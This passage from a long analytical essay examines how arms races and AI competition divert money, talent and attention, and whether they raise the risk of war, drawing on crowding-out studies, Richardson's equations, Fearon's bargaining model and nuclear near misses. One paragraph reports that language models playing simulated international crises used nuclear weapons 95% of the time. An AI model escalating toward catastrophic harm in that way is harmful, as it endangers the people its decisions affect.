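### Why some problems resist money

The economist Richard Nelson took up Paine's reply in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, where he asked why a country that could put men on the moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) described progress as very uneven. Medicine has learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill, while people have learned little about how to educate children better. He added that new technology to deal with global warming was badly needed and hard to achieve. Solar panels and batteries have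 since become about 90% cheaper, so a field that looks stuck may still make progress later.

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) partly explained this by observing that know-how advances fastest in fields with a strong applied science. By know-how he meant everything people need to know to get something done, including manual skills and ways of coordinating a team as well as machines. Such a science helps inventors see which paths are likely to be dead ends and test an idea cheaply in a wind tunnel, pilot plant or computer model before anybody depends on it. Where the science is weak, practitioners can still improve by trial and error if they can vary what they do, tell which version worked better and copy it.

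Rocket engineers can test an engine many times before anyone flies on it. Schools have no comparable way to test a new teaching method, because its results take years to appear and depend on the teacher and the children. A gifted teacher may also be unable to explain her methods clearly enough for others to copy. Doubling the budget for such a problem may only pay for more of what people already do.

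This explains schooling better than it explains hunger. Abernathy was talking about food, clothing and housing, which the United States already knew how to supply and which poor families can buy if they have the money. Congress raised Social Security pensions steeply between 1970 and 1972, which required no new discovery, and the poverty rate among Americans over 65 fell from about 25% to 15% by 1975. In his "child's play" remark, Paine treated all of poverty as if it were as hard to solve as education.

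Weak know-how may also result from earlier choices about what to study. To help particular industries, universities and public laboratories built many of the applied sciences that Nelson described. Similarly, a government that funds missile research for decades will get good missile science. However, research funding has not always been enough. Nelson noted in 2002 that breast cancer remained a major scourge despite continuing efforts against it.

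### What military budgets displace

Governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). This was 2.5% of world output, or $352 per person, and 41% more in real terms than in 2016. Only part of this spending goes on technological competition. In 35 NATO and EU countries, about 80% of defence spending goes on personnel, services and supplies.

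In the United Nations' *The Security We Need* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres compared military spending with a $4 trillion gap in financing for development. Disbanding every government's forces and giving away the savings would not close the gap. Guterres's proposals were more modest and included a yearly General Assembly debate on military spending and more open budgets. The Independent (2025) reported him as saying the evidence was clear that heavy military spending often diverts resources "from the very foundations of stability".

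SIPRI researchers Tian and Liang (2025) pointed out in *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development* that military budgets have risen while about a third of the UN's measurable development targets have stalled or gone backwards. They attributed much of the lag to a lack of funding. But the pandemic struck in the same years, and the two trends alone do not show that military spending caused the lag. Researchers have therefore looked at whether countries that spend more on arms go on to spend less on health and education.

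Fan, Liu and Coyte (2018), in *Do Military Expenditures Crowd-out Health Expenditures?*, found strong evidence that military spending crowds out health spending. They used data from 197 countries for 2000 to 2013 and estimated several kinds of public spending together, because each budget affects the others. According to the Peace Science Digest, a 1% rise in military spending was associated with a 0.62% fall in public health spending overall and a 0.96% fall in poorer countries. The estimates did not adjust for differences in the price of health care or follow what happened in later years. Another study of 29 rich countries from 1988 to 2005 found that military spending rose together with spending on health and education. Ikegami and Wang (2022), in *Does military expenditure crowd out health-care spending?*, described the question as unsettled.

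One difficulty is that a third factor can change both budgets. An insurgency may lead a government to buy weapons and close its clinics, while a rise in oil prices may let it spend more on both. One way around this is to study large military build-ups and follow each country over time. Marzian and Trebesch (2026), in *Guns and Butter*, did this for 20 countries from 1870 to 2022. They identified 114 military spending booms and found little evidence that governments cut social spending to pay for them. Most governments borrowed in wartime and used both debt and taxes in peacetime.

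Their 20 countries were mostly rich. Balima, Bebee and colleagues, in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), studied 215 defence-spending booms in 164 countries since 1946, most of them in poorer countries. The average boom raised defence spending by 2.7% of GDP and lasted more than two and a half years. They also found no cut in social spending on average, but public debt was about 7% of GDP higher after three years, which left much of the cost to be paid later.

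Some booms came with large cuts that don't show up in the average. In about a quarter of the booms, governments paid mainly by taking money from other budgets, and social spending fell by about 1% of GDP within three years, with cuts to health, education and social protection. This finding is partly circular, because the economists selected the booms that governments had financed by cutting other spending. The more useful facts are how common such booms are and that about half of the cuts fell on social programmes.

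In wartime, social spending fell in real terms regardless of how governments paid for the military spending boom. Russia's military spending was 7.5% of GDP and 20% of government spending in 2025, and SIPRI found that the civilian "social policy" part of Russia's published budget had shrunk steadily since 2022. If military build-ups make war more likely, they may affect hospitals and schools most by leading to wars.

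Poor countries have less room to borrow. *Military Spending and Crowding-Out Effects* (David, Miningou and colleagues, 2026) studied 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2023 with three methods, and the results varied by method. After a surge in the military's share of the budget, the share for health fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. The researchers found almost no effect when they looked instead at military spending that a country's economy, debts, aid and conflict deaths could not explain.

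Their preferred method gave much larger estimates. It used arms imports, each country's share of the region's military spending and American ammunition prices to isolate changes in military budgets that were unrelated to education or health. A rise of one standard deviation in the military's share lowered education's share by 1.1 percentage points after five years and health's by almost 1.3. Health gets about 7% of government spending in the region, so a 1.3-point drop is close to a fifth of its share.

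David and colleagues acknowledged that this result is fragile. It no longer holds if any one of the three measures is dropped. It also assumes that arms imports affect schools only through the military budget, but a government that is importing weapons often has other troubles that keep children out of school. They also found no significant fall in health spending per person or education spending per child. A sector can get a smaller share of a growing budget and still have as much money as before.

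They also found that military spending crowded out health spending when a country had little access to foreign aid, but found no sign of this when aid was fairly plentiful. This result matters more now than when most of the data were collected, because aid fell by 7.1% in real terms in 2024, according to the United Nations, and more countries may now have little access to it.

None of these studies can show that a build-up has no opportunity cost, since a government that borrows for fighter aircraft could have borrowed for schools. Balima and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of defence spending raises output by about a dollar. Tian and Liang cited research estimating that spending on health, education and social protection in the EU returned two to four times the amount spent. These estimates come from different countries and methods, so they are only roughly comparable. But if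 the gap between them is even approximately right, an economy can grow during a build-up and still be poorer than it could have been.

### AI investment and foreign aid

Private companies now spend on a similar scale to governments. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Much of this is for data centres. The main donor governments gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, by the OECD's preliminary count, and in 2025 the OECD expected aid to fall further.

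| | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, all countries | $2,887 billion | 2025 |
| Planned capital spending, four technology companies | up to $740 billion | 2026 |
| Aid from the main donor governments | about $212 billion | 2024 |

Aid comes from taxes, while the money companies spend on the AI race comes from their profits and from lenders and shareholders who expect a return. So although that money could have paid for three or four times as much aid, it probably wouldn't have gone to aid otherwise. If Amazon built fewer data centres, it might build warehouses, buy back its own shares or borrow less, and investors would mostly put their money into other profitable investments.

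Some of the $740 billion might reach charities. Americans give away about 2% of national income, and about 6% of that goes to international causes. If investors received the whole sum and donated at those rates, less than $1 billion would go to international causes. A legislature could tax the companies more heavily and spend the proceeds on aid, but it could do that with or without an AI race.

AI data centres compete with other projects, such as wind farms, for transformers, electricians and connections to the power grid. Where these are scarce, the company that can pay more gets them first, and others have to wait until supply catches up.

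Government budgets are a better place to look for a direct transfer. In February 2025, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that he would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for higher defence spending. His development minister resigned over it. Aid is easier to cut than hospital funding because the people who lose it do not vote in the donor country. The studies above could miss a cut in aid because they measured domestic social spending.

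Some aid cuts had other causes. The United States also cut foreign aid sharply in 2025, but its military spending fell by 7.5% that year, mainly because it approved no new military aid for Ukraine. The Trump administration objected to much of the foreign aid itself, so it had reason to cut it even without an arms race.

### Scientists and engineers

Talent is harder to expand quickly than money, because training a physicist takes about a decade. If the number of researchers is fixed in the meantime, part of any new research money will only raise their pay.

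In 1998, the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American federal research spending, much of it on defence, raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers. He estimated that studies that ignored this effect had overstated by 30% to 50% how much research the money bought. Companies with no government contracts had to pay the higher wages too, so they could afford less research.

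Defence took about four-fifths of the American government's research and development budget around 1960 and still takes about half. This gives some support to King's complaint about where the best brains were going. But Balima and colleagues cite more recent work showing that defence research leads private companies to spend more on research. The two findings are partly compatible, since a company that pays its scientists more is also spending more on research.

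It is less obvious where the talent would have gone without the races. West Germany and Japan spent little on military research after 1945, and their engineers became famous for cars, machine tools and cameras. These products made both countries richer, and richer countries can afford better hospitals. But the engineers did not turn to ending poverty or war, because employers were not paying them to.

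The AI companies' competition for researchers looks similar. In June 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers of that size suggest that the supply of these researchers cannot grow fast enough to meet demand. A university or public health agency that needs one cannot compete. Without the AI race, though, many of these researchers would probably have gone into finance or advertising technology.

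### A finite pool of worry

Attention might be scarcer than money or talent, since nobody can borrow it or train more of it. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea of a "finite pool of worry": as people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. In an early study that seemed to support it, Argentine farmers who became more worried about the climate worried less about politics. If the idea is right, an arms race could make people worry less about climate change or poverty even if it took no money from efforts to address them.

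A recession can draw attention away from a shared problem. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Searches measure attention, however, and people who stop looking something up may worry about it just as much.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much stronger test because it gave people a major new worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that concern about climate change had not fallen. In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, compared surveys and social media posts from the pandemic. Attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. People who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the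 other.

So people's attention seems to be limited, while their capacity for worry may not be. The limit on attention probably matters more for governments, because foreign ministers have only so many hours and legislatures only so many days in session, however much ministers and legislators care. But these studies concern a disease and a recession, and no comparable test has measured whether rivalry between states crowds other problems out of politics. A rivalry that lasts for decades may leave more room for those problems than a pandemic does in its first months.

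Rivalry can also draw attention to a shared problem by accident. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson credits Apollo with inspiring the American environmental movement, because people saw the whole Earth from space for the first time. His list of results, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, includes Earth Day and the Environmental Protection Agency. He probably gives Apollo too much credit. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue in 1962, and Congress passed its first Clean Air Act the following year. Ivie said that none of this had helped Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, get a second grocery store.

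### Budgets that rivalry creates

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that Soviet schools were better than theirs. For years, bills to provide general federal funding for education had failed in Congress because of fears of federal control and disputes about funding church schools and segregated schools, even as the Cold War was making segregation a diplomatic embarrassment. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, suggested to its chairman that they call the next bill a defence bill.

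The National Defense Education Act, which became law in September 1958, provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress kept renewing it, and its student loans continued under another name until 2017. The act is strong evidence that competition does not always draw on a fixed stock of money and talent. Its funding did not come out of an existing education budget, and some of it trained scientists, whose shortage had limited research.

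The act provided only about $250 million a year, when the country was spending about $47 billion a year on defence. It favoured subjects that seemed useful against the Soviet Union and did little for children who could not read. In 1965 Congress passed the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, which President Johnson presented as part of his war on poverty. It gave more than $1 billion a year, mostly for schools with poor children. Sputnik may therefore have brought federal money for education several years earlier without being the only way to get it.

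Military build-ups tend to leave governments larger. Marzian and Trebesch found that debt rises and later falls after a military spending boom, while tax rates and revenues stay higher for 15 years or more. According to a Kiel Institute press release, tax revenue is still 20% to 30% higher a decade after rearmament. Once the build-up is over, a government can spend that revenue on pensions or clinics that voters might never have agreed to fund with new taxes. But citizens pay the higher taxes in the meantime, and the next government could cut them or spend the money on more weapons.

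Germany is a recent example of this. For years its "debt brake" had kept the government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP, and repeated appeals to borrow more to repair railways or cut emissions had failed. In March 2025, alarmed by Russia and unsure of American protection, parliament exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit. The same package created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate. The governing parties needed the Greens' votes to change the constitution, and the Greens' conditions included €100 billion for climate measures.

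## Arms races and the risk of war

The weapons that Germany has been buying since 2025 may make Germans safer, but Russia can respond by building more of its own. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker pacifist, described this process with a pair of equations. If x is one state's stock of arms and y is its rival's, then

- rate of change of x = ky − ax + g
- rate of change of y = kx − ay + g

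Here k is the reaction rate, which measures how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The cost, a, is how much the burden of a state's existing arms slows its further arming. The grievance, g, makes a state arm even when its rival has no weapons. Richardson let these values differ between the two states, but the results are easiest to see when both states have the same values.

If both states start with no arms, they stay equally armed, and their stocks stop growing when kx + g = ax, or x = g/(a − k). If the cost a and the grievance g are both 1, the outcome depends on the reaction rate k.

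| Reaction rate (k) | Each side's arms |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settle at 2 |
| 0.9 | Settle at 10 |
| 1.1 | Grow without limit |

In the top row, when each side has 2 units of arms, its rival's arms add 1, its grievance adds 1 and the cost takes away 2, so its stock stays the same. In the bottom row, the reaction outweighs the cost at every level, and the build-up keeps getting faster. States that react slightly more strongly can therefore end up with far more weapons.

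A high reaction rate can also help states disarm. Suppose k is 1.1 but the states feel goodwill instead of grievance, so that g is −1. If they start with 9 units each, they will disarm completely, because each cut leads to another, but if they start with 11 each, they will race.

Richardson's model fits the years before the First World War well. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about 50% between 1908 and 1913. But many other formulas would fit a few years of rising budgets, and Richardson's equations don't show that an arms race leads to war. A race without limit has to stop somehow, but it could stop without war if one side ran out of money or the two sides negotiated. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. It takes a different theory to explain why leaders who do stop to think might still choose war.

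### When waiting is worse than fighting

As Fearon's $100 example showed, there is normally a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. An arms race doesn't necessarily change this. If both sides double their forces, they have wasted money, but each may be as likely to win as before. For a race to cause a war, it has to create one of the obstacles to bargaining that Fearon identified, either private information or a commitment problem.

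Competition in technology can raise the risk of war in two ways. When weapons are secret, each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, so both may expect to win. Fast technological change also creates a commitment problem, because it can shift the balance of power before the two sides have finished dividing what is in dispute.

Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, but B is about to deploy a new weapon that will cut A's chance to 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything for both years.

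- If A fights now, it gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = **1.5** on average.
- If A keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 this year. Next year B can dictate terms, and A will accept anything worth at least as much as fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The total is **1.1**.

So A attacks, even though B expects only 0.3 from the war and would gladly offer A a better deal. B could promise A everything this year and 0.6 next year, which would leave both better off than fighting. But next year B could get 0.7 by going to war, so it would have no reason to settle for the remaining 0.4. Even if A were the better negotiator next year, it could not push B below 0.7, so A's total would be at most 1.3, still less than 1.5.

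Neither side in this example is mistaken about anything, so better intelligence or more openness would not prevent the war. A smaller drop in A's chance of winning would prevent it. If that chance fell only to 0.7, peace would be worth up to 1.6 to A, and A would have no reason to attack. If it fell to 0.6, A would be indifferent between war and peace. The size of the drop matters because B can compensate A only with what is available this year, and A can lose more than that from a sudden drop.

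Greece came close to a preventive war against the Ottoman Empire in 1914. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered dreadnoughts too, but they would arrive later, and that delay created the danger of war. According to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and his chief of staff began seriously exploring an attack before the Ottoman ships could enter service. They argue that the outbreak of the First World War, when Britain seized the Ottoman dreadnoughts for its own fleet, prevented the attack.

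Germany's part in that larger war is more disputed. Military Strategy Magazine describes a common view that fear of falling behind in armaments led Germany to give Austria-Hungary its full backing in July 1914 and then to attack France. It argues instead that the great powers' habit of threatening and outmanoeuvring one another drove the arms race. If so, the race may have affected the timing of the war more than its likelihood.

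### What the statistics show

Because individual cases are so open to dispute, political scientists have studied many of them together. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he fitted a smooth curve to each side's arms spending, measured how fast spending was rising and multiplied the two rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the disputes that followed an arms race, 82% became wars, compared with 4% of the others.

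These results did not hold up. Wallace multiplied the two sides' rates of build-up, so a very rapid build-up by one side could produce a high score by itself. He also counted each pair of countries in the world wars as a separate dispute, so those two wars supplied most of his evidence. Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticized the coding and the index and then tried to replicate the finding. Using disputes from 1816 to 1970 and a new definition of an arms race, he found that the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance.

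*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and it remained after Sample removed the contested pairs from the world wars. The table includes one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes involving major powers.

| | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without one |
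|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes in the bottom row would have become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Even in these data, almost three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

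Nioutsikos and colleagues report that Sample later found the link between arms races and war held among major powers only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain the change, or major powers may have fought each other too rarely since then for any pattern to show.

Arms races and war could also be correlated because hostile states both buy weapons and fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Because earlier researchers had studied only disputes, their data also left out cases where an arms race deterred two states from having a dispute at all.

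Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed both problems. They identified arms races between strategic rivals (states whose leaders regard each other as enemies), whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races between 1816 and 1993 made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that arms races deterred either. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, 21% of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 8% of the rest.

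Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes just some of the effect of hostility, because two rivals may arm in the years when they hate each other most. In Sample's work, build-ups before 1946 were linked to war independently of rivalry, which makes it less likely that hostility explains everything. Wallace called arms races "an important early warning indicator" and said they might also play a central role in escalation. There is much better evidence that arms races are a warning sign of war than that they play a central role in escalation.

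The largest recent study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), seems to point the other way. It followed 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next two or three years. A 12% rise in spending was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Since countries were in conflict 26% of the time, that is a fall of about half a percentage point.

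Countries often arm because they expect a war, which should make military spending look more dangerous than it is. The economists therefore think the true effect of spending is at least as favorable to peace as they estimated. But a country that is growing richer may both spend more on its army and become less prone to civil war, which would make spending look safer than it is.

Benmelech and Monteiro's result is weaker evidence about arms races than it first appears, because it comes mostly from civil wars, where a stronger army may discourage rebels. In the data on individual countries, spending had no clear effect on wars between states. In the data on pairs of countries, the two sides' joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between them. It was associated with less conflict only when the researchers also counted indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies,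 and that sample had only 61 conflicts. In democracies, a 12% rise in spending was associated with a 3.6% fall in the long-run risk of conflict, but in autocracies the same rise was associated with an increase of about 0.8%. Higher spending was also associated with more deaths in the wars that occurred.

None of these statistics measures technological competition very well. Spending data show how much two states bought, but not what the weapons could do or whom they were meant for. Some datasets record no mutual build-ups between Greece and the Ottoman Empire or Turkey, despite four wars and the dreadnought race. States also replace old weapons whether or not they have a rival. The strategist Colin Gray, cited in War on the Rocks, looked back on 25 years of research, including his own, and concluded that nobody could usefully define the term "arms race". His conclusion is too sweeping, since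 Greece ordered its dreadnoughts because of the Ottoman ones. But researchers with only budget figures often cannot tell such a case from a coincidence.

### Nuclear deterrence

The nuclear arms race is the one most likely to have prevented war. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years but never fought a major war against each other. Nuclear-armed states have clashed on a smaller scale, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999, but none of these clashes grew into a large war.

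In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon explained how nuclear weapons can protect a state from invasion. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield, which protects it from invasion as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet it can deter the United States without help from a powerful ally.

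In the example of A and B, nuclear weapons increase the losses from war. If A's loss rises from 0.1 to 1, attacking now is worth 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 to A. Peace is worth at least 1, even if B takes everything next year. A therefore has no reason to start a preventive war, however fast B is catching up.

This is an argument for having nuclear weapons, and it supports racing only up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the 1980s, while North Korea appears to deter invasion with a few dozen. But competition did help make weapons less vulnerable to surprise attack. In the early 1950s, such an attack could have destroyed bombers on their airfields. Each side's fear of the other led to missile submarines, which are very hard to find, and a country that expects its weapons to survive an attack has less reason to fire them first.

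Deterrence does not end all danger either. Fearon compared war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on strength, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. But the risk is real, and sooner or later one of these bids could lead to nuclear war.

### How close the accidents came

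Some of the risks of the Cold War were unintended. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, wrote that deep uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba and to several near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

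Warning systems also failed. On 9 November 1979, American command centres saw what looked like a full-scale Soviet missile attack, and fighter aircraft took off before officers found that a training scenario had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported the alert as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

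People who trust deterrence can point out that someone caught the error each time. In 1979 and 1983, the staff could also doubt what they saw because neither side had much reason to attack. But on the submarine, and perhaps in Petrov's bunker, much depended on who happened to be there. An arms race can put more weapons on alert and leave people less time to check for computer errors, even though it does not cause those errors.

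The absence of a nuclear war so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since, the chance of reaching today without one would have been about 46%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 10%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high yearly risk, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is tiny or high enough that a nuclear war would probably happen within a century or so.

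Deterrence may thus have made deliberate war less likely while leaving people exposed to accidental war. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, a study for philanthropists, divides the dangers of rivalry into three groups: war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. It examines seven effects and concludes that more intense competition would probably make most of them worse, but it acknowledges great uncertainty about their size and, for some, about whether competition raises or lowers the risk. This is hard to settle for nuclear weapons, for example, because they discourage attacks but can also go off by mistake or encourage other countries to build their own.

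### Faster decisions and uncountable weapons

AI is entering this rivalry while the nuclear powers are arming again. The United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their nuclear arsenals, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes several ways an AI race could make war more likely, apart from the danger of losing control of the AI.

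AI could leave leaders less time to decide. If one side's systems can find and attack targets within minutes, the other may feel it has to automate its response. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to retaliate if its leaders were killed, and that weaker states losing ground might find automation tempting. An automated system would have no equivalent of Petrov's doubts unless its designers had anticipated them.

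Simulations give some reason for concern. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that in a King's College London study, language models playing out international crises used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Human players may also behave more recklessly in a game than real leaders would, because nobody dies. The article argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts people from more realistic threats. In a crisis, a leader seems more likely to rely on an AI system's advice than to give it the launch codes.

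AI capabilities are also much harder to measure than missile arsenals. Analysts can photograph a missile silo, but a company can improve an AI system without changing anything visible from outside, and tests of these systems are imprecise. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons. Both sides could therefore sincerely expect to win, which is a severe form of the problem of private information.

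Sudden progress could create the commitment problem as well. If one country's AI began improving itself very quickly, its rival might fear a shift like the one from 0.8 to 0.2. *Triple Risk* gives reasons to doubt that the rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where tensions are already high.

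### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The risk of war depends heavily on whether AI could make nuclear retaliation impossible. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states imposing their preferences on weaker ones. If AI removed that check, attacking early would again look attractive to a state that was falling behind.

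Fearon doubted that AI would let a state overcome its enemy's nuclear deterrent. The state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at almost the same moment. If such an attack had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed about 37% of the time. An attacker could improve the odds by aiming several missiles at each target, but it could never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

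Defenders also have cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder, such as building decoys, disconnecting their command systems from outside networks or choosing a course of action by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict. A state whose missiles could no longer get through might smuggle bombs into the other country instead. Russia's concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

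Pimpale (2026) challenged this confidence in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. The two views may differ mainly over how much time the weaker state would have to respond. Fearon's countermeasures would probably work if it had years to prepare them, but a very rapid advance might not allow that long. Some of the countermeasures would also make accidents more likely. A bomb hidden in a foreign city or a missile that nobody can contact after launch would be dangerous during a false alarm. Fearon also warned that restoring deterrence could bring a costly and dangerous arms race.

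Fear could make war more likely even if he is right about the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stressed that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons has the same reason to strike first as one that is right to think so.

### Whether faster would be safer

Kreps argued that the risk of misjudgement makes the period before AI reaches general human-level ability the most dangerous, because states do not know what their rivals have or intend. She concluded that a faster and more open advance would shorten that period. AI with general human-level ability could then forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals who ran similar simulations would be less likely to misread each other.

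Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumed that governments and rival companies could follow progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. But if racing encourages secrecy, going faster may make progress harder to see. Kreps recognized that a country that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage. She also expected full general AI to take 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, who argued in the same volume that unrestrained competition invites disaster, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the ambiguous period is nearly over, and governments have had little time to prepare for what follows.

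Greater clarity about each side's strength would reduce the risk of war from private information, but it would not solve the commitment problem. A and B go to war even though they know everything about each other's strength, because the shift in power is so large. If the shift happens sooner, B has less time to compensate A. A faster AI race could therefore prevent wars that start from misjudgement while encouraging wars that start from an accurate view of the future. Slow, visible progress would be safest, but a race encourages countries to move quickly and hide their progress.

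A state can also make itself less vulnerable to falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warned that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. They proposed making a country's AI industry more resilient, much as submarines made nuclear arsenals harder to destroy. In the two-year example, A has no reason to attack if it can keep next year's chance of winning at 0.6 or above. Unlike an arms control treaty, resilience doesn't need the rival's agreement, but it could still alarm the rival, because a country better able to survive a conflict may also be more willing to start one.

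## When rivals cooperate against shared dangers

A country can make its own industry more resilient on its own. It cannot stop fallout, end a pandemic or repair the ozone layer alone, because other countries can undo its work. Rivals have therefore tried to reach agreements about such dangers. Some attempts failed and others worked very well, even between the same two superpowers. These attempts can be compared by who stood to gain, who could cheat, whether anyone would have noticed the cheating, and how rivalry affected the result.

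### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group advising the American government, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading thinker, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turn uranium into bomb material. The advisers did not trust inspection alone, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its own plants around the world. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would know, and it would still need perhaps a year to build bombs.

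The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, then work out controls. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not resolve the dispute, because the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

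Both countries would probably have been better off without the arms race that followed, but the order of steps in each side's plan would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs, and then relied on Washington to surrender them. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could find out what Soviet laboratories were doing. Here the commitment problem applied to both sides.

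Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan, because the two countries were competing over the technology they would have had to hand over. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and showed no sign of wanting to stop it. The Americans exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

### Who got the Covid-19 vaccines

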